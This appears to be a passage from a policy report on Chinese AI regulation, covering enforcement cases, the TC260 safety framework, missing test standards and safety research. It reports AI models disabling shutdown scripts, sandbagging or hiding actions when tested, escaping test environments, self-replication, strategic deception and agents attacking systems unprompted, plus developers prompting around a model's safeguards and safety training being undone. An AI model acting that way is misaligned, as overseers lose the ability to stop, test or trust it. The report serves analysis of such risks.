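| AI misuse, Shanghai only, late April to June 2025 | 820,000 | 1,400 | 2,700 agents |
| AI applications, first phase, April to early July 2026 | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 sites, apps, agents and other products |
| AI applications, second phase, to 2 September 2026 | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 sites and apps |

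The Shanghai figures come from TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025), the first-phase figures from the CAC, and the second-phase figures from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). All are rounded. The "agents" that Shanghai took down were probably mostly chatbot characters and simple custom bots, not systems that do long tasks on their own.

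These totals are large, but it is hard to learn much from them because the CAC does not say how many items of each kind they include. An item could be a fake earthquake, an advertisement for a face-swapping tool or a joke about an official. According to United Daily News, the examples the CAC chose to publish from the second phase included fake disaster footage, celebrity face swaps and AI versions of classics such as *Journey to the West* with lurid new plots. Xinhua also mentions agents with sexually explicit profiles or dialogue.

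Local offices also run campaigns. According to etnet, the targets of one in Beijing in March 2026 included fabricated news about politics and disasters, as well as people who sold tools for removing AI labels.

### Cases against companies and developers

In July 2024 regulators in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without a security assessment or a filing, one of them Lingxiang Zhiwen AI (灵象智问AI). They ordered both to stop the service. Geopolitechs called the Shanghai investigations almost a year later the first publicly disclosed penalties of their kind. That description can still be right, because a summons is not formally a penalty.

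On 19 June 2025 the Shanghai regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao (筑梦岛), a popular companion app, over vulgar content from its virtual characters. According to MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025), the regulator told the company to fix its content moderation immediately, and in particular to get better at catching material harmful to minors. The summons doesn't seem to have solved the problem. OECD's *AI Virtual Companion Apps Expose Minors to Sexual and Violent Content* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident database, reports that in May 2026 the app was again among several found producing sexual and violent content that minors could often reach.

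ByteDance is the best-known company to be punished. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against its video editor Jianying, character app Maoxiang and image and video generator Jimeng AI (Dreamina) over failures in labelling AI-generated content. Regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and had the people responsible "strictly dealt with", etnet reported. AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* notes that the CAC gave no details of what that meant.

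Regulators punished a much smaller company in Sichuan more severely, ordering its chatbot and image generator, a WeChat mini-program, offline. The program had neither visible nor hidden labels, but the company had also skipped its security assessment, so the two cases aren't quite comparable. In another case from the CAC's September list, a Jiangsu company ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models. It had not done a security assessment either, and received a warning.

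The harshest punishment went to two people behind AlienChat, a companion app released in June 2023. They had connected it to an overseas language model and written system prompts (standing instructions the model receives before each chat) that got around its limits on sexual content. The app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and took in 3.63 million yuan (about $500,000). Police arrested the two in April 2024 after a user complained.

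Investigators sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29 percent, as obscene, Yangtse Evening Post reported. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one such chat.

The defence said that the prompts were meant to make the characters livelier and more human, and that a private chat between a user and a machine does not spread anything. The trial court agreed that the chats had not circulated in the usual sense. It instead convicted the pair of *making* obscene material for profit, because they had designed the app to produce it and had real control over the output, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判*. On 3 December 2026, a Shanghai appeal court changed the offence to making *and spreading* obscene material but kept the sentences of four years and eighteen months, ITHome reported.

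The trial court held the developers criminally responsible for pornographic text that a model wrote after they had deliberately weakened its safeguards. The same reasoning could presumably apply to someone who prompted a model to write malware for customers. But the judges relied on the developers' control over the output as well as the missing safeguards, so the argument would be weaker against a company that merely released a model with poor safeguards.

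In another case like AlienChat, a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang, convicted six people in September 2026 who had altered a generative model to sell sexual chats and images, according to Sina Finance.

### Cases against users

Police mostly pursue people who use AI to make things up. In the first half of 2026, they handled more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours and punished over 190 people, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局公布 10 起 AI 造谣典型案例* (2026). Those cases were about 2 percent of the roughly 8,000 online rumour cases police reported for about the same period, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》公安部：今年已偵辦網絡謠言案件8000多宗* (2026).

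In November the Ministry of Public Security published ten examples. Three people faced criminal measures, one for faking the collapse of a glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, one for faking a flood at a Guangzhou night market, and one for posing as a police officer. The others got administrative penalties for offences such as inventing reports of a norovirus outbreak, swapped exam papers and a 4.6-billion-yuan seizure of smuggled rare earths, or using a public figure's likeness without permission to sell goods on a livestream.

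In other cases, the authorities protected companies from false stories. In one, police acted against a man who claimed that a carmaker's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

Some of these fakes could clearly cause panic. Others seem mainly to have embarrassed a school or a company, and outsiders have only the police's account of what was false.

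### The cases by type

Sorted by their main offence, the known cases look like this:

| Type | Examples | Heaviest known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | No company or developer named | – |
| Pornography | AlienChat; the Yuyao group | Four years in prison |
| Rumours | Fake bridge collapse; fake flood | Criminal measures |
| Fraud and impersonation | Fake police officer; celebrity likeness used to sell goods | Criminal measures |
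| Missing registration or assessment | Two Chongqing websites; Jiangsu company | Order to stop the service |
| Missing labels | Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI; Sichuan mini-program | Order to take the program offline |
| Harm to minors | Zhumengdao | Summons and order to correct |
| Dangerous capability | None | – |

The Mondaq review reached a similar result for 2025. It found that local penalties were mainly about content safety and registration.

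The published record is far from complete. The CAC and the police choose which cases to publicise, presumably to warn other companies, and they often leave out the company's name and the size of the fine. Even basic statistics are scarce. When Shanghai released figures from the 2026 campaign, MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* called them a "rare glimpse" of enforcement. The table therefore shows which kinds of case officials are willing to publicise, but not how common each kind is.

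No company in the table was publicly punished for a chatbot's political answer, but regulators plainly care about what chatbots say about the Party, since they test models on it before release. Perhaps the filters catch nearly everything, or perhaps officials prefer not to publicize what a chatbot said about Xi Jinping. Either way, the published cases can leave out subjects that matter a great deal to regulators.

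### Could frontier risks be handled in private?

The same could be true of frontier risks. Officials might deal with a dangerous model before its release, in an unreported meeting. The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests that China already has the means to do this.

A list of punishments may not show much of what China does about AI safety. The filing process lets officials hold back a public chatbot without giving a reason. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China's approach to loss of control relies on developers' duties, standards, security assessments and outside testing, little of which would lead to a recorded punishment. Companies may also have tested many models without publishing the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published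 safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

Regulators have also shown some interest in cyber misuse. In its July 2026 report on the campaign, the CAC noted that MiniMax had blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. In December the police ministry advised companies to get better at recognising and stopping high-risk requests, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). A criminal who used a chatbot to break into a company would probably be recorded as a hacker in the statistics. Police reported more than 1,900 hacking cases in roughly the first half of 2026 but did not say how many involved AI.

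The case for private enforcement is much weaker for biological weapons and loss of control. The standard test before release requires no questions on either. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led safety benchmark begun in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. TC260's 2025 guide to AI emergencies tells companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities immediately, such as those that happen five times in a day or affect more than 10,000 users. Enforcement could happen through this private channel, but the Mondaq review's examples of serious incidents are grave violations of the Core Socialist Values and large data leaks.

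The political checks on chatbots were also private, but they became known because employees talked to reporters. Similar accounts of officials testing a model for help with pathogens, or delaying one because it resisted shutdown, would be strong evidence that regulators privately police these dangers. The lack of leaks doesn't rule out such tests, which might involve fewer people and stricter secrecy. But for now, the claim that regulators privately police these dangers rests mostly on what the system would allow officials to do.

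## The national risk framework and its turn to loss of control

China's public enforcement record contains no case about a dangerous AI capability, but TC260 has written about such capabilities in growing detail, mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. The first version described AI competing with humans for control as a future possibility. Two years later, the committee described models that had reportedly disabled their own shutdown scripts.

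### Who writes it and whom it binds

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the work on all three versions, which came out during China's annual cybersecurity week. CNCERT, the emergency response team that later warned about OpenClaw, organised the drafting of version 2.0. The acknowledgments in that version include universities, government-linked institutes and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer. Xinhua lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies first among the drafters of version 3.0, and OhmyNews, a Korean news site, counts 26 participating organisations.

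The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators may still use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies, China Daily reported. The technology analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that under version 3.0, developers should validate safety during training, but independent evaluators have no enforceable right to see that training. Outsiders may therefore never find out if a developer does the validation badly.

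The framework matters mainly as a source of standards. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn the framework's guidance into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI content, were in force by September 2025.

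Labelling is an encouraging precedent, though perhaps a misleading one. The deep synthesis rules had already required labels since 2023, and it is much easier to check whether a label's lettering is tall enough than whether a model would resist being shut down.

Sheehan and Singer considered whether version 2.0 of the framework was mostly diplomacy and concluded that its main audience was domestic. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to standards in China. Some readers suspect that the framework is mostly diplomacy. It comes with an official English translation, and the day after version 3.0 appeared, a foreign ministry spokesperson cited it when asked about American researchers' warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*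 (2026).

### Three groups of risk

Version 1.0 divided risks into two groups, inherent and application. Version 2.0 added a third, which the official English text calls "secondary" and other translators call "derivative", according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. Version 3.0 keeps all three groups.

| Group | Where the danger comes from | Examples in version 3.0 |
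|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing systems | Invented answers, poisoned data, models that deceive their evaluators |
| Application | What people or AI systems do with the technology | Agents with too many permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
| Secondary | Wider effects on society | Damage to social structures and the environment, AI escaping human control |

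Each group has a matching set of technical countermeasures. A chapter on governance covers measures such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision. Another gives guidance for each stage of an AI system's life, from research to everyday use. In version 2.0, this guidance included keeping logs, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities and being able to restore an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs.

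The countermeasures vary a lot in quality. These are three from version 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer describe them:

| Risk | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Terrorists learn to make weapons | Keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training |
| People lose control of an AI system | "Circuit breakers" and one-click control for extreme situations |
| Flaws spread from open-weight models | Assess the spread of flaws more closely |

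The first measure, removing documents with weapons knowledge from the training data, is specific but solves only part of the problem. The drafters themselves warned that terrorists might get this knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while answering. A model can still retrieve documents that were removed from its training data.

The second works only if the AI can't interfere with the switch. The third is hardly a countermeasure, since it includes no steps for dealing with a flaw once someone finds it.

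### Grading a system

Version 1.0 of the framework mentioned grading AI systems only as an idea. Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, and on where and how widely people use it. Regulators in each sector are supposed to turn these factors into detailed rules.

Suppose Banyan, the invented Guangzhou company, sells hospitals an agent that reads patients' records and orders their medicines. The use is dangerous because a wrong dose can kill someone. The level of intelligence is also fairly high, since the agent plans and acts instead of only answering questions. "Considerable" seems a sensible grade if one small clinic uses the agent and a doctor approves every order. The grade should probably rise to "major" if 300 hospitals let it place orders by itself, because one error could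 harm patients in all of them before anyone noticed. A health regulator could reasonably choose different grades.

The scheme works less well for a powerful unreleased model. Such a model has few users and no public use, so it looks safe on two of the three factors, even if it is intelligent enough to be dangerous. How well the scheme handles loss of control therefore depends largely on whether a high level of intelligence alone can produce a high grade.

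Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard that could settle this. Its working title, which SESEC translates as "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application", suggests it will mainly grade products in use.

### From a future scenario to reported incidents

Version 1.0 was China's first framework of this kind and discussed frontier risks in some depth, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, The Straits Times reported. Version 2.0 added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A later commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle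 to threats to human survival.

Not all official institutions treated loss of control as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control "medium-low priority", considering it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. It ranked data leaks from chatbots higher, at medium priority, because it considered them much more likely.

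In version 3.0, TC260 moved part of the problem into the present. Under inherent risks, it has an entry for models whose behaviour departs from what people expect. To finish a task, such a model may break rules, take system permissions without authorisation, bypass safeguards, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box next to this entry describes three kinds of behaviour from industry reports:

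- After users told them to stop, some models kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models that recognised a test deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a more favourable evaluation.
- To raise their test scores, models exploited weaknesses in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside.

The box names no models and reports no tests by the committee, so it adds little to the evidence that these behaviours occur. It does show that TC260 takes that evidence seriously enough to treat the behaviours as technical flaws that a developer might have to fix. Full escape from human control is still among the secondary risks. If the incidents are real, CAICT's low ranking of loss of control also looks harder to defend, because it was based on loss of control being unlikely soon.

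The second behaviour is a particular problem for TC260 because it could let a model pass the committee's own chatbot test and behave differently afterwards. According to the box, this behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations, but the chatbot standard contains no check for it.

Version 3.0 also changes the principle of preventing loss of control, which now singles out agents whose behaviour goes out of control and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. The preface goes further by warning about AI that improves itself (recursive self-improvement), but it sets no threshold at which a developer should slow down or tell the government.

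### Autonomous attacks and the agent appendix

Version 3.0 distinguishes three ways AI could disrupt cybersecurity. First, it lets unskilled attackers carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Second, attacks can adapt faster than defences built on fixed rules. Third, an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack another system because that helps it finish, even if no person has malicious intent.

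A second box explains how this could happen. Developers give agents access to networks and files, and the ability to run programs. If sandboxing and monitoring are weak, a bad step in an agent's reasoning can lead directly to a real action. According to TC260, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, got past the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

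This blurs the usual distinction between misuse and loss of control. A company that screens only its users' requests for signs of hacking would miss an attack that began with a harmless request, such as one to fix a slow database.

The agent appendix deals with such problems largely by managing access. It takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, more than the other two appendices together. Like TC260's July guidelines, it calls for narrow permissions, human approval of high-risk operations and cancelling a retired agent's credentials, according to OhmyNews. Every agent should also have its own identity, and organisations should stop any processes a retired agent leaves running. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure.

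The comparison is good, but it also shows the approach's limits. Identity checks and narrow permissions will stop many accidents and make it easier to find out which agent did what. They are less effective against an agent that looks for weaknesses in the permission system itself, as the models in the first box reportedly did with their test environments.

### Weapons knowledge and open models

Version 1.0 mentioned that AI could help malicious people get knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Version 2.0 added missiles and explained in more detail how this could happen. Sheehan and Singer call this explanation perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably involves some knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

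The drafters also called for shared guidelines on catastrophic risks, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes, and version 3.0 repeats the call. Such guidelines would need to define a catastrophe. The paper proposes a threshold of at least billions of dollars in damage, which it describes as consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and with California's frontier AI law.

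According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 contains the Chinese government's first authoritative discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. The drafters worried that a flaw in a popular base model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models".

In version 3.0, TC260 identifies a more basic weakness, which is that people who download a model can remove or bypass its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy with an update. The committee also criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. Both criticisms are fair, but the access that lets outside researchers inspect an open model more thoroughly also helps people who want to remove its safeguards.

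Version 3.0 also has rules for people who download and use open models. A state television interviewer said it names forbidden acts and draws "red lines", according to the transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Since the framework has no legal force, crossing a red line brings no penalty unless the act breaks another rule.

### Illegal content and foreign export controls

Political content appears throughout the same list of risks. In the entry on attacks that bypass a model's safeguards, TC260 identifies the harm as the model possibly outputting "illegal information". An American laboratory writing about the same attacks would more likely mention instructions for making a weapon. The Chinese phrase can include those, but it also covers criticism of the Party.

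The word "alignment" also has two uses. In one entry, it means training a model to absorb safety rules. In another, false or biased training data damages the alignment of the model's values and may lead to illegal output. The same training methods could make a model refuse to help build a bomb and make it give the official answer on Taiwan.

OhmyNews lists further concerns that it does not find in American documents, including threats to the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. The appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

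The framework classifies foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI. According to its entry on supply chains, certain countries use these controls and their technological monopolies to maliciously block the global AI supply chain. A foreign government's trade policy is not a flaw in a model, although a chip shortage could disrupt an AI service that a hospital relies on. The classification makes more sense under the broad meaning of *anquan*, which can include the security of China's AI industry.

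The passages on shutdown and deception may still be sincere, since a committee can worry about both. DigiChina's *Forum* points out that the leadership has since adopted the phrase "inherent and secondary risks". But a regulator who wants to act on "the risks in the framework" has a very long list to choose from. Matt Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that before Anthropic's Mythos appeared, Chinese leaders had opened AI safety for discussion but had not made up their minds about it.

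### Standards and emergencies

TC260's working group on AI safety is responsible for much of the next step. Its head is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. China's plans for technical standards already included frontier risks in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The committee's known priorities for 2026 relate more closely to products already on the market. They include companion chatbots and agents, for which a mandatory standard is in preparation.

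In September 2025, TC260 also published an emergency response guide for providers of generative AI on how to classify security incidents, grade them at four levels and respond. China's general plan for cybersecurity incidents also has four levels: ordinary, relatively major, major and particularly major. TC260's guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

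That omission could matter in practice. If one of Banyan's models copied itself to an outside server once during a test, without affecting any users, officials would surely want to hear about it. But the incident would meet neither of the guide's numerical triggers for an immediate report (five occurrences in a day, or more than 10,000 users affected).

Companies can still adapt the guide. Lawyers writing on Mondaq recommend it as a basis for handling agent incidents such as unauthorised operations, mistaken payments and failures that spread from one agent to others. They say such incidents need a different response from ordinary cybersecurity emergencies. After a data leak, for example, a company mostly has to fix the security flaw and inform people, but when an agent keeps repeating a harmful action, the company has to stop it first.

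### Which dangers have a test

For this comparison, a risk has a testable standard only if a published Chinese standard tells assessors what to do and what result counts as a pass. By early December 2026 the publicly known position was roughly this:

| Risk | Testable standard |
|---|---|
| Forbidden content in answers | Yes, at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable |
| Hidden backdoors in a model | Partly: regular checks, but no pass mark |
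| Knowledge of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | None |
| Help with malware or hacking | None |
| Attacks that an agent starts by itself | None; the agent standard might cover them |
| Resistance to shutdown | None; the agent standard might cover it |
| Different behaviour under test | None |
| Recursive self-improvement | None |
| Removal of an open model's safeguards | None |

Resistance to shutdown is probably the easiest gap to fill. An assessor could give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway through and check whether every process had ended. If the agent stopped in all of 1,000 independent trials, the assessor could be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 0.3 percent of the time under those conditions. The removal of safeguards would also be fairly simple to measure. The assessor could give a team a fixed budget to retrain the model, then ask the model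 dangerous questions.

Weapons knowledge is harder to assess because the work requires experts and publishing the questions might help a terrorist. A standard could publish only the method and keep the questions secret.

Different behaviour under test is the hardest of all to assess, because a model that behaves safely only when tested will pass. Assessors could compare how it behaves in an obvious test with how it behaves in a copy of a real workplace, but the comparison is useful only if the model doesn't detect that the copy is also a test.

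## Safety research in state-affiliated institutes and universities

Most of the people who could write the tests China lacks work at universities or state-backed institutes. Since February 2025 they have had a joint body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It mostly represents China abroad, while its members do the research.

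### How CnAISDA came about

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended, Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, trace how a small group of well-connected Chinese experts then worked to create a Chinese one. In June 2024 several Chinese panelists at a Beijing conference supported the idea. A month later the Party leadership adopted the goal of building a supervision system for AI *anquan*. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions and apparently bid to become the national institute.

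CnAISDA is a network that includes most of the candidate institutions, among them Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose one. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body with little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent economic development interests in a group made up largely of safety experts.

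The association launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes a diplomatic need for it, because the existing AI safety institutes had formed an international network that at first excluded China.

Four people stand out among its builders:

- Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
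- Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council.
- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a Tsinghua security centre. The association's website did not list Fu in mid-2025, but Fu announced the launch in Paris and in a newspaper article.
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

These researchers take catastrophic risk seriously. The government may back them for different reasons. Singer and colleagues think it mainly wanted a place in international discussions.

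### How it differs from the British and American institutes

In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, and its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, published in October 2026, still describes it as a network of people employed elsewhere. By contrast, Britain gave its AI safety institute £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

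CnAISDA has a vaguer status than the British and American institutes, which are government organisations. Fu Ying wrote that it was "established with government support", but it isn't clear which part of the government gave that support. Singer and colleagues mention the state planning commission as one possibility.

Both foreign institutes test advanced models themselves, for example for their ability to help with cyberattacks. CnAISDA does not, although some of its members do. It has still gained some visibility in China. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and it reissued a set of company safety commitments under its own name.

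The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. The difference may be a matter of tact, but it also suits a body that has to reassure foreign scientists without worrying officials who want growth.

### The main research centres

| Centre | Tie to the state | Examples of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | Frontier risk evaluations, cyberattack benchmark |
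| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Works as a safety institute for the city of Beijing | ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests for models and agents |
| CAICT | Industry ministry | Safety reports and tests |
| BAAI | Government-backed | Safety evaluations |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | State academy | AI ethics and safety, cyberattack benchmark with Shanghai |
| Tsinghua University | State university | Attacks on models, agent security, governance |
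| Peking University | State university | Alignment, backdoors in agents, AI deception |
| Fudan University | State university | Watermarks, safe use of tools, self-replication |

Zeng directs the Beijing institute as well as working at the Academy.

ChinaTalk points out that none of the big state institutions exists mainly for safety. BAAI trains its own image and video models. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the InternLM family of language models, though it comes closest to being an exception because it has a dedicated safety programme. CAICT advises a ministry whose job includes promoting the industry, though it sells no chatbot itself. Ding reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT has invited companies to register for its latest round of tests.

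Universities are not independent of the state either. Their presidents are generally Party officials, and their research priorities tend to follow national goals. Yao and other professors have still publicly warned about human extinction. Ties to the state may make them less likely to criticise a particular Chinese company or agency, though that is hard to measure.

### Counting the papers

The best figures on the field come from Concordia AI, which keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. The later figures here come from its July 2026 report, as reported by EconoTimes (*China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*, 2026).

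| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 on average |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

Output has grown more than ninefold in under three years. The last two figures are for single months, which can be unusually busy or quiet, but the increase is too large to be explained by that variation. Some of it presumably reflects the growth of AI research in general.

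The 2024 edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* included preprints as well as published papers, provided that Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It covered only work on large models or AI models for scientific research, which excluded many relevant papers on smaller models. It also left out military AI and work on protecting systems from theft or intrusion, unless it also concerned how safely models behave.

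Concordia AI identified the leading groups from the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers usually appear. A group qualified if one of its members was listed there on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified in 2024, compared with 13 on the previous list, which had used much less strict criteria. By 2026 there were 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored about one in ten papers.

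Alignment, or making models behave as people intend, was the most common topic in 2024. Interpretability, or explaining what happens inside a model, was rare, partly because researchers often study it in models too small for the database. Other groups worked on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on backdoors in shopping agents and on the misuse of chemistry models. By late 2025, Chinese researchers were also publishing on how to measure the risk of self-replication, according to Concordia AI.

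Some of the papers combine frontier safety with official values. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. The laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

CAICT's 2025 report found that Chinese evaluations generally concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more attention to frontier risks. Concordia AI's count rose from 6 papers to 57, which shows that frontier safety research is growing. But the count leaves out most research on content control, so it can't confirm or refute CAICT's finding, or show whether frontier safety research has overtaken that work.

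### Who pays for it

Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, argues that a lack of money holds back Chinese AI safety more than a lack of concern does. Corvino writes that independent organisations have "basically no money" and that graduates who want to work on AI risk full-time have few places to do so. Corvino estimates Western philanthropic spending on AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year.

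Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, and most large donors prefer established causes such as education. Foreign money can't easily fill the gap, because a 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits that had received 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad came to rely on domestic donors for a similar share.

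There is no comparable figure for Chinese spending on AI safety. About 10 percent of donations went to scientific research, but EconoTimes notes that the data do not list AI safety separately or show how much independent groups receive. Donation figures also exclude the salaries of university and institute researchers.

The lack of philanthropy hasn't stopped people from publishing, but it probably affects which questions they study. A university laboratory can easily measure how often a jailbreak works. It would be much harder to fund a long investigation of whether a state-backed developer keeps its promises, or work on an idea that no ministry yet considers respectable. Corvino remembers that in 2019 many ideas now fairly mainstream in AI safety sounded like science fiction, and that independent researchers could work on them anyway.

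### Shanghai's frontier risk evaluations

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. The laboratory also published test results, which *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers) says build on global best practices. The technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers more than 20 models and seven kinds of risk, according to *Chinese AI* (The Cognitive Revolution).

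The report sets two thresholds for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning. If a model crosses it, the developer should add safeguards and control the model's release. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
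| Self-replication | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Strategic deception | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models above the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical harm | Could not rule out that most were above the yellow line |

The seventh risk was collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line on any of them.

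The biological result is the least reassuring. A model can answer hard laboratory questions correctly and still be of little use to someone trying to grow a pathogen, so question-and-answer tests alone can't show how much help the model gives. The report's conclusion allows for this limitation and calls for more detailed study of how an attack would happen.

The laboratory set the thresholds itself, and no regulator has to act when a model crosses one. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the clean results on cyberattacks are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the design includes a result that would mean "stop", which the national chatbot test lacks.

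### Why safety training comes undone

Developers spend months training a model to refuse dangerous requests, yet a little further training can undo much of that work. A group at Peking University tried to explain why in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which won a best-paper award at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025.

The paper's argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so the researchers describe what a model has learned by how efficiently it compresses different sets of data. A model first learns from a large body of general text, then from a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. If the first set is *k* times as large as the second, the theory predicts that training on new data will change the model's fit to the small set roughly *k* times as fast as its fit to the large one. If *k* is 1,000, the good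 behaviour fades about a thousand times as fast as the general knowledge. The researchers compare this to a spring that snaps back.

In one set of experiments, the researchers trained models to give safe answers and then retrained them on unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as the theory predicts. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models trained on more general text.

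The mathematics depends on simplified assumptions about the data, and the experiments used models that are small by current standards. "Resist" is also slightly misleading, because the result doesn't depend on the model wanting to keep its old behaviour. But the result matters for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it further. If the effect keeps growing with model size, adding a few more safety examples before release won't protect a large open model for long.

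### Cyberattacks and agents

*PACEbench*, by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests whether AI models can break into realistic computer networks. A model may face several machines without knowing which it can attack, may have to combine several weaknesses, and may meet real defences such as a web application firewall, which filters hostile traffic. Earlier benchmarks often gave the model a single machine known to be vulnerable.

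The researchers tested seven frontier models in 2025. Concordia AI reports that some succeeded on simple tasks with a single weakness but did much worse on networks with several machines. None got past the real defences. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

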